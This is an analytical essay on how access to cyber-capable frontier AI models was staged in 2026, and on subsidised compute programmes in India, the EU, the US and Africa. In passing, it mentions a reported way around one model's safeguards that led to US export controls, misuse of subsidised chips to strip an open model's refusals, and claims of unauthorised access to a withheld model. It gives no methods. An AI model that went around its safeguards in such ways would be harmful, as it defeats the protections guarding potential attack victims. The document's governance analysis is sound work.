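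Budgets are a problem as well as staffing. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) relays an argument from the International AI Safety Report that organisations spend too little on resilience because the benefits are widely spread. A small bank that repairs its systems quickly also protects the banks it exchanges payments with, but those banks don't help pay for the engineer.

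The case for delay is therefore weaker for poorly staffed organisations than for the companies that usually argue for it. Delay postpones some attacks on these organisations, which has some value, but most of those attacks will happen later if no one uses the time to install repairs. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how well a society can cope with harm from AI. Before relying on the argument for delay, a developer could use such indicators to check which countries can make use of a six-month head start. Where a country can't, the best use of the delay is to give early access to the people who maintain software on its behalf, such as a vendor that can install a repair for hundreds of banks.

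### When to widen and when to narrow

Before restricting a model, a developer should write down what signs would justify changing the restriction. Otherwise the restriction tends to stay, because the people who gain from it are already customers and the people who lose are not.

| Sign | What to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards tested | Outside testers have had several weeks to break them, in several languages | Admit the next group |
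| Flaws patched | Most affected machines have installed the repair | Loosen limits on finding flaws of that kind |
| Substitutes available | An open model does as well on the same tests, and criminals can afford to run it | End the exclusion |
| Rising abuse | Confirmed cases per thousand accounts reviewed | Tighten safeguards for the kind of work involved |
| Leaked accounts | Logins from unfamiliar places, or access keys for sale | Suspend the account and replace the keys |
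| Jump in capability | The model completes whole attacks where earlier ones managed only parts | Stop widening and test again |

Abuse counts are easy to misread. If a developer bans 20 accounts in March and 60 in April, abuse may have increased, or the developer may have hired reviewers who read Swahili and can catch abuse it previously missed. Dividing bans by the number of accounts reviewed helps, but better reviewers will still find more abuse in the same accounts.

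A scheduled access review can come too late if model capabilities jump. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A model that could do one-hour tasks would reach about 2.8 hours after a year at the slower rate and 5.9 hours at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A developer that reviews its restrictions every six months could miss a change like that, so a surprising test result should be enough to trigger a review.

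Withdrawal also hurts people who did nothing wrong, as the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did in June 2026. A developer can usually close a single account if it finds a stolen key, and it can block a dangerous skill while leaving the rest of the model running. If the developer has to cut off a whole group of users, it should give notice and keep an older model available unless waiting is dangerous. Lower-resource users need this most, since they seldom have a second supplier or the staff to switch.

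Even on a hosted service, an attacker who has already used the model to find a flaw or write an attack tool still has that knowledge or tool after losing access. But the developer can stop further use, so it is reasonable to widen hosted access step by step and correct mistakes.

### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

A developer can take down a model's download page, but anyone who has the file can put it back online. People given the weights in a limited release can also post them. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers who asked for it.

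Governments can only affect access to future models. Uren reported in July that American officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that Beijing was considering limits on exporting open-weight models. Either measure could lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models, which would keep closed developers' restrictions useful for longer. Neither would remove the copies of GLM-5.2 and Qwen that people already have.

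Publishing weights should be the last step and require the strongest evidence. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3: it held the weights back for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in a controlled environment, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools.

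Two weeks is long enough to find a serious fault in the safeguards, but the small bank would have installed only eight of its 150 repairs in that time. Some of the extra testing also covered safeguards that people can remove after downloading the model, so it helped users of Z.ai's hosted service more than anyone worried about the downloadable weights.

### Whether small steps need staging

Some people who want AI companies to be careful still doubt that staged release does much for most models. They point out that few releases are much better than what the public already has. If a new hosted model is only slightly better at hacking than the last one, criminals gain little from getting it on the first day, and a slow release mostly delays honest users. A company that tests its models well, blocks harmful requests and watches for misuse may not need stages. These sceptics accept that staging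 matters more when a small improvement could make a catastrophe possible, and that no company yet carries out those other measures well enough to rely on them.

They are right about routine updates to hosted models. In the example above, withholding a tiny improvement prevents almost no misuse, so excluding people does more harm than good, and vetting them also costs money.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a new model is only a small improvement. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a modest new version number but was far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws. Small improvements also add up, so a developer that compares each model only with the one before it may never see a reason to stop. It should compare each new model with the last one it tested thoroughly, and with the best model that criminals can already download. If both differences are small, it can release the hosted model to everyone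 at once, perhaps after a limited group has tried it for a few days to catch faults.

The sceptics' argument against staging is much weaker when a company publishes model weights, because the company cannot correct a misjudged release afterwards, and the safeguards that were supposed to make staging unnecessary no longer work.

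## Regional compute and subsidised use

An organisation that passes every check may still be unable to pay. Suppose a small water utility gets access to Claude Mythos 5.2 and asks it to look for flaws in half a million lines of billing and pump-control code. At about ten tokens a line, one reading takes 5 million tokens, and an AI agent that returns to each file ten times reads 50 million. If it also writes 5 million tokens of notes, tests and proposed repairs, then at the list price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, the review costs

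$$50 \times 8 + 5 \times 40 = 600 \text{ dollars}$$

The same review would have cost $1,875 at Mythos Preview's April prices. Anthropic says a faster mode of Mythos 5.2 costs twice as much as the normal one, so a utility that needed the review quickly would pay $1,200.

How affordable a $600 review is depends on how often the utility needs one. If the utility spends $30,000 a year on computing, one review takes 2% of that budget, monthly reviews take 24%, and weekly reviews cost more than the entire budget. A university researcher would need $12,000 to test Mythos once on each of 20 programs of this size. Most of the African data scientists in the Brookings survey who paid for cloud chips could afford no more than $1,000 a month.

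The tokens also produce only a list of suspected flaws and draft repairs. If an engineer needs 40 hours at $50 an hour to check the list and install the repairs, the labour costs $2,000, more than three times the price of the tokens.

An open-weight model is not always much cheaper. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a price guide from the Indian government's AI programme, lists a March 2026 price of about ₹3,176 an hour (about $35 at 90 rupees to the dollar) for a machine with eight graphics chips that can run Llama 3.3 70B. To finish the review in ten hours, the machine would have to generate about 140 tokens a second, which is plausible if it processes several files at once. The review would then cost about $350, using an older model that is much worse at finding flaws. Keeping the machine running for a month would cost the utility about $26,000, regardless of use.

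Renting an open model by the token avoids paying for idle hours. At the early-2025 prices in the clinic example, processing the same number of tokens with DeepSeek v3 would have cost $19.

Public programmes mostly share chips, which people can use to run and retrain open models, while AI companies mostly give credits for their own closed models. Sunbird AI, which retrains models for Ugandan languages, would benefit from shared chips. The water utility would do better with credits, because Anthropic does not let anyone download Mythos and run it on public hardware.

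### India's shared chips

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.15 billion) over five years. Cloud companies buy the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and bid to rent them out through a public portal. The government then pays part of the user's bill. A government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, put the average lowest bid at ₹115 per GPU hour and the subsidy at up to 40%. At the full 40%, the user pays ₹69, close to the ₹65 (72 cents) that ministers now quote.

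Prices vary widely around the average. The eight-chip machine in the price guide costs almost ₹400 per chip per hour, so even with a 40% subsidy a user would pay more than three times the advertised rate.

Counts of India's chips also vary greatly, because officials and reporters count them at different stages.

| Date | Stage | GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Offered by bidders | 14,517 | Rajya Sabha |
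| June 2025 | Approved in the first two rounds | 34,333 | Outlook Business |
| June 2025 | Installed | About 17,300 | Outlook Business |
| February 2026 | Available through the portal | About 40,000 | Takshashila Institution |
| February 2026 | In use | 15,114 | Takshashila Institution |
| February 2026 | Announced as an addition | 20,000 | NeGD |
| October 2026 | In the latest bidding round | 10,000 | Business Standard |

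The installation figures come from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, and the figures for use come from *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), an essay by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution. The minister for electronics and IT announced the extra 20,000 GPUs at a summit in Delhi, according to *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) from NeGD, the government's e-governance division. The number of GPUs a minister can truthfully announce may therefore be more than twice the number in use.

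Few people use the portal. Takshashila counted just over 300 users in February 2026, and IndiaAI has shown 197 on the portal's front page. By August the government had approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, with 9.3 million GPU hours, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to startups and small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

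The 9.3 million hours probably cover only a small part of the subsidised work. The 15,114 chips in use in February would reach that total in 26 days of continuous use. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* gives the total subsidy as ₹13.26 billion, which would buy about 115 million GPU hours even if the state paid the full average price. The most likely explanation is that most of the money goes to the few companies building large Indian models, even though the programme is meant to spread computing power, and that the government counts their hours separately.

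According to ANI, those firms have launched models from Sarvam AI with 30 and 105 billion parameters, a model from Gnani.AI that takes in and produces speech, and several multilingual models from the BharatGen consortium. Public institutions have also put 20 AI tools from the mission's competitions into use. The Ugandan clinic lacked support for speech and local languages, so these are sensible things to subsidise. But ANI's figures count launches and don't measure whether a nurse in Bihar finds any of the models useful.

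### Europe's AI Factories

The European Union's shared facilities, called AI Factories, each combine a public supercomputer with training, data and technical help. *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that runs the machines, lists 19 factories and 13 smaller "antennas", which were to open gradually during 2026. EuroHPC expects the largest to have about 25,000 advanced AI chips each.

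Part of this capacity is already in operation. Lemke and Schneider (2025), in *The European Union's AI Factories*, counted 24,000 advanced chips in the main AI section of the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, and 4,480 in Barcelona's MareNostrum 5. Between the end of 2021 and January 2026, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects (a node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer). That total includes weather models and other science, so it is a weak measure of AI use.

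The EU also wants "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, at €4 billion to €5 billion apiece. Lemke and Schneider wrote in October 2025 that the EU planned to choose five by the end of that year. In March 2026 EuroHPC had not yet opened the competition and planned to do so that spring, so startups that need chips this year can't rely on the gigafactories.

Startups, small firms and researchers pay nothing. LUMI, the factory in Finland, offers beginners a small "playground" within two working days. People who know how to use a supercomputer can get up to 50,000 GPU hours within four working days, which would cost about $36,000 at India's subsidised rate. Larger requests take longer.

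Lemke and Schneider found that the factories suit research better than business. Universities and research institutes dominate the groups that run them, and most factories offer general services despite having promised a special focus. A company can rent more chips from a commercial cloud as soon as its app becomes popular, but a public factory gives it a fixed allowance for a fixed time. Their think tank, interface, argues in another brief that public computing should fit the needs of startups that apply AI, many of which don't train enormous models. The Ugandan clinic's app developer would have the same difficulty, because a three-month grant is enough to retrain a model but doesn't cover running it for nurses after the grant ends.

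### The US National AI Research Resource

The US scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), connects researchers and teachers with computers, models and data that government agencies and companies contribute. It began as a pilot in January 2024. Bruch reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) that it had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in two and a half years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, counts over 800 projects and more than 25 private partners. NSF doesn't give the number of chips, and the only figure for total capacity comes from *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the grant-writing company Granted AI, which puts it at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations per second.

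In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the scheme. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, this money is for operations and cannot buy machines. It will pay for a single portal, training and staff who help users. If teams keep arriving at the pilot's rate of about 360 a year, the award works out at roughly $19,000 for each new team.

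One of the pilot's projects could be useful far beyond America. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes doctoral students at the University of Utah who test how accurate and reliable compressed language models are. Compressed models need less computing power, so the results could help a clinic choose a model for its laptop without having to apply for an account.

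### African plans

Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, announced in March 2025 that it would install Nvidia's AI chips in South Africa and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The following month, at a summit in Kigali, African governments endorsed a proposal for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and charitable money. In June 2025 Italy and the UN Development Programme opened an AI hub in Rome to support African projects, including by improving access to computing power.

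Announcing a fund does not by itself give anyone access to chips. India's experience suggests asking how many chips the operator has installed, how many are in use, who is using them, and what those users pay. Local chips would shorten connections and could keep data on the continent, but Cassava is a business, so the price barrier would remain unless somebody subsidised the users.

A subsidy at India's level could more than double the GPU time a data scientist can rent. With $1,000 a month, they could rent about 1,385 GPU hours at the subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour, enough to keep two chips running almost continuously. At ₹140, roughly the lowest unsubsidised bid for an Nvidia H100 in India, the same budget would rent about 640 hours.

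The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking lists Tunisia as an eligible country, so a startup in Tunis can apply for free time on European supercomputers, while Sunbird AI in Kampala cannot. Adding Uganda to the list would be quicker than building a supercomputer there, but Ugandan researchers would depend on decisions made at EuroHPC's headquarters in Luxembourg.

### How shared compute screens its users

Someone could use publicly subsidised chips to remove an open model's refusals, retrain it on hacking material or generate scam messages. The programmes screen mainly for eligibility and merit, which catches some of this misuse by accident.

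In India, applicants for subsidised compute sign in with a government digital identity and upload documents. IndiaAI requires a researcher to have an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), at least 150 citations in total, or a paper in a highly cited journal. A startup needs experience in AI, official recognition, and either ₹5 million in annual revenue (about $56,000) or ₹10 million in funding. After registering, users submit a project proposal. The system automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU hours, and a committee decides on larger ones once a month.

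These rules would stop an anonymous fraudster, but also a capable student with no publications or two friends with an idea and no investors. Yet an approved user who asks for 4,900 chip-hours gets them without a committee reading the proposal. That is enough to run eight chips for almost 26 days and retrain a small open model for almost any purpose.

EuroHPC reviews applications against the conditions of each call, and users must report on their results afterwards. In the United States, Bruch lists seven duties for NAIRR's new centre, including training, user support and a forum for feedback, but none is screening for misuse.

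| Programme | What applicants have to show | Checks on use |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI | Digital identity, evidence of eligibility and a proposal | Approved network addresses, secure login, regular audits |
| EU AI Factories | An application that meets the conditions of the call | A report after the project |

India's checks on the use of subsidised compute mostly protect accounts from theft. An auditor could use them to confirm that the right person logged in, but not to find out what that person trained.

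Light screening is reasonable for most of this work, because the extra risk is small. A criminal group can rent chips commercially or steal a cloud account, so it has little reason to identify itself to a government programme. The larger danger is an approved user who sells spare hours or lends a login. Programme staff could reduce it by comparing each project's computing pattern with its proposal. A team that said it would train a speech model for a few weeks should have to explain why its chips are generating text all day. Staff could also ask anyone who wants to retrain a model on hacking or biological data to apply separately, regardless of how many hours they request.

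India's screening applies to the subsidy, not the chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes an official who wants suppliers to sell computing time "for the right price to anyone globally". A foreign customer paying the commercial rate would therefore face only the supplier's own checks, even though the supplier bought the chips for a public programme.

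### Credits from AI companies

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI promised defenders with small budgets $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its vetted cybersecurity programme, along with training and technical help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. A credit is worth its list price to a utility that would otherwise have paid that price, but it costs OpenAI only the computing used to provide the service.

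OpenAI started with the United States, where it gives priority to water and electricity companies, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain open-source software. It said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries "in the coming weeks", but did not name them. OpenAI wants recipients to use up the money within six months, by early March 2027, so a utility in a country that joined in December would have only half that time.

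A billion dollars is a lot of computing for such organisations to use in six months. If 10,000 of them shared it equally, each would get $100,000, enough for 166 reviews as large as the water utility's at Mythos's price, though OpenAI's prices differ and some of the money pays for training. The small bank's one specialist, who installs four repairs a week, could install about 104 in six months, so the bank would fall behind even if each review found only one flaw. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* makes a similar objection, that many of these organisations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect.

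OpenAI has tried this on a smaller scale. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and help. According to OpenAI, the teams checked their code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked, all without interrupting water service. That is encouraging, but the teams had just been attacked and could get help from OpenAI's engineers. The new commitment is a thousand times larger, and its recipients will feel less urgency and probably get less individual attention.

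Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund is much smaller, at $35 million in credits. It supports organisations that help secure open-source software, with grants for repairs to widely used programs, automatic scanning that other projects can copy, and designs that make whole classes of attack impossible. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants.

Dollar for dollar, funding repairs to free software is probably the better design for poor countries. A Ugandan clinic can't apply to OpenAI's fund until Uganda becomes a partner country, but if Anthropic pays for a repair to the free software on the clinic's laptop, the clinic gets it with the next update, and nobody has to assess Uganda's courts or the clinic's paperwork. The money still has to reach a maintainer with time to do the work. Anthropic had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, and cash, unlike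 credits, can pay salaries. At the $150,000 a year used above for a security analyst, that would employ 26 people for a year.

### The Oxford proposals

In September 2025 a workshop at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School considered how countries outside the rich world could share in AI's benefits. Its proposals appeared three months later in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which urged India to adopt them at the summit it was about to host.

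The workshop's most developed idea is a public AI infrastructure modelled on UPI, the payment system that lets Indians send money between any two banks by phone. Participating countries would share small, efficient models, datasets in many languages, and common interfaces that developers could build on. The first hub could use India's national supercomputers to provide computing credits, host models, and train officials and developers from partner countries. Signatories would commit to open-weight models, culturally representative data and responsible licences.

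The supercomputers have less room for this than the proposal suggests. India's National Supercomputing Mission (2025) gives 60% of each machine to the institution that hosts it, 20% to the mission's own applications and 20% to nearby institutions and small firms. Ugandan developers would have to compete for that last 20% unless India changed the rules. The thousands of underused GPUs on the IndiaAI portal would be a better place to start, and opening them to partner countries might not require new machines.

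The workshop also proposed changes to intellectual property, citing medicine, where patent pools let several manufacturers make a drug under shared licences and companies charge poor countries less. Lower prices for poor countries would be easy to apply to AI, since a developer can charge a Ugandan hospital less per token than an American one. Patent pools would help less, because a factory with the recipe and a licence can make a drug, but a licence to an AI patent doesn't include the weights or the chips to run them.

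One of the two remaining proposals is a review, led by researchers from developing countries, of how deployed AI helps and harms people there. It would add to the limited evidence of misuse in poor countries. The other proposal is for countries to form partnerships around shared needs, such as cloud computing, training or reliable supply chains, instead of dividing themselves into North and South.

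### Chips that sit idle

Critics of these programmes argue that hardware is useless without skilled people, electricity and data. Low use in India seems to support this argument. In February 2026, about 38% of the portal's chips were in use, and in October the official who wanted to sell computing time abroad told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

Two weeks later, however, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to obtain chips, memory and power. Chips can sit idle during a shortage if the people who need them can't easily get them. Takshashila blames slow approvals. A startup that applies for more than 5,000 hours on the 2nd of a month waits until the 10th of the next month for a decision, and it may value that time more than the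 money it saves. The subsidised price also applies to approved projects, while many companies need chips to run a finished product for customers every day.

So a lack of skills is at most part of the explanation in India, though it may matter more where there are fewer engineers. Lemke and Schneider expect the European factories near large pools of AI talent to attract the most users, which would increase the total amount of research but hurt regions that are already behind.

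Indian suppliers have so far carried much of the cost of idle chips, which is why they asked to sell abroad. In the new round, the government will buy five years of time on 10,000 chips in advance and allocate it as people apply, so taxpayers would pay for any hours that nobody used. At the official's example prices of ₹57 and ₹168 an hour, the purchase would cost between ₹25 billion and ₹74 billion, or a quarter to seven tenths of the entire mission's original budget.

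Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the government should spend more on data. Computing power gets cheaper each year without subsidy, he says, but good recordings and texts in India's many languages won't appear without funding. The fall in Mythos's price since April supports his claim about computing power. But later price cuts don't help a team that needs chips this year, and language data is of little use to a team that can't afford to train on it. For a country like Uganda, his argument suggests renting chips instead of buying them and spending the savings on recordings, which keep their value longer than chips do.

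Unreliable power is a weaker objection to shared computing than to local computers. A data centre can have its own generators, and the user needs electricity only for a laptop and a connection. Where blackouts are frequent, this is a good reason to put the chips in a few well-run data centres, which also makes it easier to serve several countries from one site.

### Depending on one supplier

Credits can leave the recipient dependent on the company that gave them. Suppose the water utility runs a weekly review on free credits. Its staff learn one company's tools and adapt their procedures to them. When the credits run out, the reviews cost $31,200 a year, more than the utility's entire computing budget. It must then pay, switch suppliers or stop, and switching takes staff time that it doesn't have. Access can also end without warning, as it did for every customer of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in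 June 2026.

The effect of credits ending depends on the job. A utility that uses them to fix twenty years of flaws in old software keeps the repairs, but a clinic whose patient app depends on free tokens loses the app. Credits therefore suit one-off work, and a funder that wants to support a daily service should commit money for several years or help the user move to a cheap open model. Recipients can protect themselves by storing their instructions, test cases and findings outside the supplier's system, so that they can switch to another model.

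Shared chips are more flexible because they can run any open-weight model, but they also create dependence on foreign companies. Most of India's first-round chips came from Nvidia. The German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) fears that large American cloud companies could control gigafactories that taxpayers helped fund. It wants the EU to reject bids in which non-European providers dominate.

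The models can come from abroad too. In November 2026 Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) described public anger at Sarvam AI, one of the companies the IndiaAI Mission had supported, for selling access to Chinese models. Two days earlier, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) had reported that Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned against relying on foreign models. The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and Sarvam said its commercial service ran on privately bought chips, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the larger problem is that India selects favoured companies without building the industry around them.

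The critics are right that running a Chinese open-weight model on an Indian computer is a form of dependence, but it is milder than relying on an account with a foreign company, because nobody can withdraw the model. Indian engineers would still rely on Chinese companies for the next version, which might never come if China limited exports of weights.

Takshashila proposes that the government give users vouchers they could spend with any cloud company whose systems met common standards, so a team could leave a slow or expensive provider and keep its subsidy. In return, users would have to publish the models and datasets they produced. This rule would need an exception for dangerous capabilities, or a security team that used public money to train a model to write exploits would have to publish it.

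## How access to the strongest cyber models was staged in 2026

Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by number of customers, applied in April 2026 for access to Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest AI model for finding software flaws. There seems to be no public record of an answer. Money was not the obstacle, since the bank earned R9.5 billion (roughly half a billion dollars) in the six months to August 2026 (Moyo, 2026, *Capitec’s fintech income surges amid MVNO gains*). Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government kept changing who could use such models.

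| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public and starts Project Glasswing | Roughly 50 partners get the model |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | About 150 more organisations become eligible |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public gets Fable 5 with hacking work blocked, and vetted users get Mythos 5 |
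| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both new models | Every customer loses both |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol | A small group of defenders gets Mythos 5, and about 20 customers get Sol |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public |
| 21 August | Anthropic's Claude Security product starts scanning with Mythos 5 | Enterprise customers get the findings but not the model |
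| October | Anthropic opens its three vetting tiers | Vetted organisations, and individuals for defensive work |
| 30 November | Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's US government cloud | Vetted American public-sector teams |

### The first fifty partners

Anthropic had good evidence for withholding Mythos Preview in April, though much of the news coverage left out the caveats. The South African news site TechCentral reported that AISI, the British government's testing body, had judged the model far better at attacking computer systems than any it had tested before. The Australian magazine Lawyers Weekly pointed out that AISI's practice networks had no defenders watching them, and that the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The model also failed AISI's test on industrial systems.

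These caveats weaken the claim that Mythos Preview could have broken into JPMorgan Chase. They matter much less to the same claim about a small bank with one security specialist, because nobody watches that bank's network at night either. The test was fairly realistic for the organisations that a public release would have endangered most.

Most of the launch partners named in CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, such as Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, make or maintain software that other organisations depend on, so they are the right ones to start with if a developer can admit only a few. JPMorgan Chase is a weaker fit, since a bank that repairs its own systems mostly protects its own customers.

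By June the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an older Anthropic model. Some of the programme's members reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst used the model to review eight systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

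Most of these figures come from companies with an interest in justifying their privileged access, but Mozilla's are easy to believe because anyone can inspect Firefox's code. The figures also show how much outsiders were missing. If one analyst can do months of a team's work in twelve days, an excluded bank with its own analysts loses a lot each month it waits for access.

The restriction may not have fully held even at the start. In April, Capacity (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had gained access to the model.

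### The June list

Anthropic quadrupled the programme on 2 June, when its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers and many software vendors. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times got a list from a person familiar with the matter. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays the report, lists Canada, eight countries in western Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) and five in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea). None of these is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia, and India is the only one that isn't rich. The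 list has only 14 countries and Anthropic spoke of more than 15, so a member or two may be in other regions. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* says that the new members also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and that Anthropic had not confirmed the full list.

The way Anthropic chose its partners explains part of the pattern. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Counting the people affected is a sensible way to find the software whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, but an attack that shut down the entire power grid of a country of ten million people would fall far below that threshold. The South African bank Capitec has 26.6 million active clients, and South Africa has about 63 million people, so no bank that serves only South Africans could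 qualify on that measure.

A developer could also consider what share of a country's population an attack would hurt. An attack on Capitec could affect a number of people equal to about two fifths of South Africa's population, while an attack on 100 million Americans would affect less than a third of the United States. Ranking applicants by both measures would have required Anthropic to add a few places and would probably have put some African and Latin American institutions on the list.

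Anthropic said it intended to reach many more countries later, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number is 200,000, Glasswing had room for one in a thousand of them after two months.

### Fable 5 and the export order

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had been looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it was able to release Fable by giving up precision. The safeguards blocked all users from using the model in risky areas such as cybersecurity, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). The release therefore did little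 for a small bank outside Glasswing, which needed the cybersecurity capability that Anthropic had held back.

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around Fable's safeguards that would let users look for software flaws. The company called the problem narrow.

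The order did not fit that worry, because a trick for getting past a safeguard works whatever the user's nationality. Under the order as written, an American criminal could have gone on using it. The government probably sorted people by nationality because export-control law does. Repairing the safeguard, or temporarily blocking the kind of request that got through, would have dealt with the trick without affecting teachers and translators.

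Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but the damage was limited because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before the shutdown.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the company had resolved the White House's concerns. Fable, the safer model, stayed unavailable for a few more days. Restoring the less restricted model first makes sense if the danger is an anonymous user who gets around the safeguards, since the defenders had been vetted, but it makes less sense if the danger was never serious. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in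 the industry saw "any factual basis" for the action.

### From the developers' lists to the government's

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order that set up an officially voluntary review of advanced models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the framework gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could get much the same result with export controls, which gave developers good reason to take part in the reviews.

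OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol two weeks after the Commerce Department's order. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it, and OpenAI named none of them, according to an Associated Press report in AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The case for holding it back was therefore weaker than for Mythos Preview. OpenAI conceded that the model might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools, and it described the preview as a step towards wider release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one, without law, process or oversight.

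The government's role soon grew, though how much is disputed. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the story. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve AI releases. Both statements could be true, since the sources were describing early access and the official was describing releases. OpenAI had already said that the administration approved Sol's first customers, and Anthropic wrote in August that it was expanding Glasswing in collaboration with partners in the US government. This is good evidence that officials influenced who got early access, but weaker evidence that they made the final decision.

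Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the government exercised this control through a programme called Gold Eagle. Anthropic describes Gold Eagle as an effort to coordinate the repair of flaws, which sounds more like the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that CNBC said the White House had launched with companies that week. The difference matters to outsiders because a clearinghouse that shares information about flaws and repairs could help a bank in Johannesburg that will never have access to the model, while a list of approved users would not.

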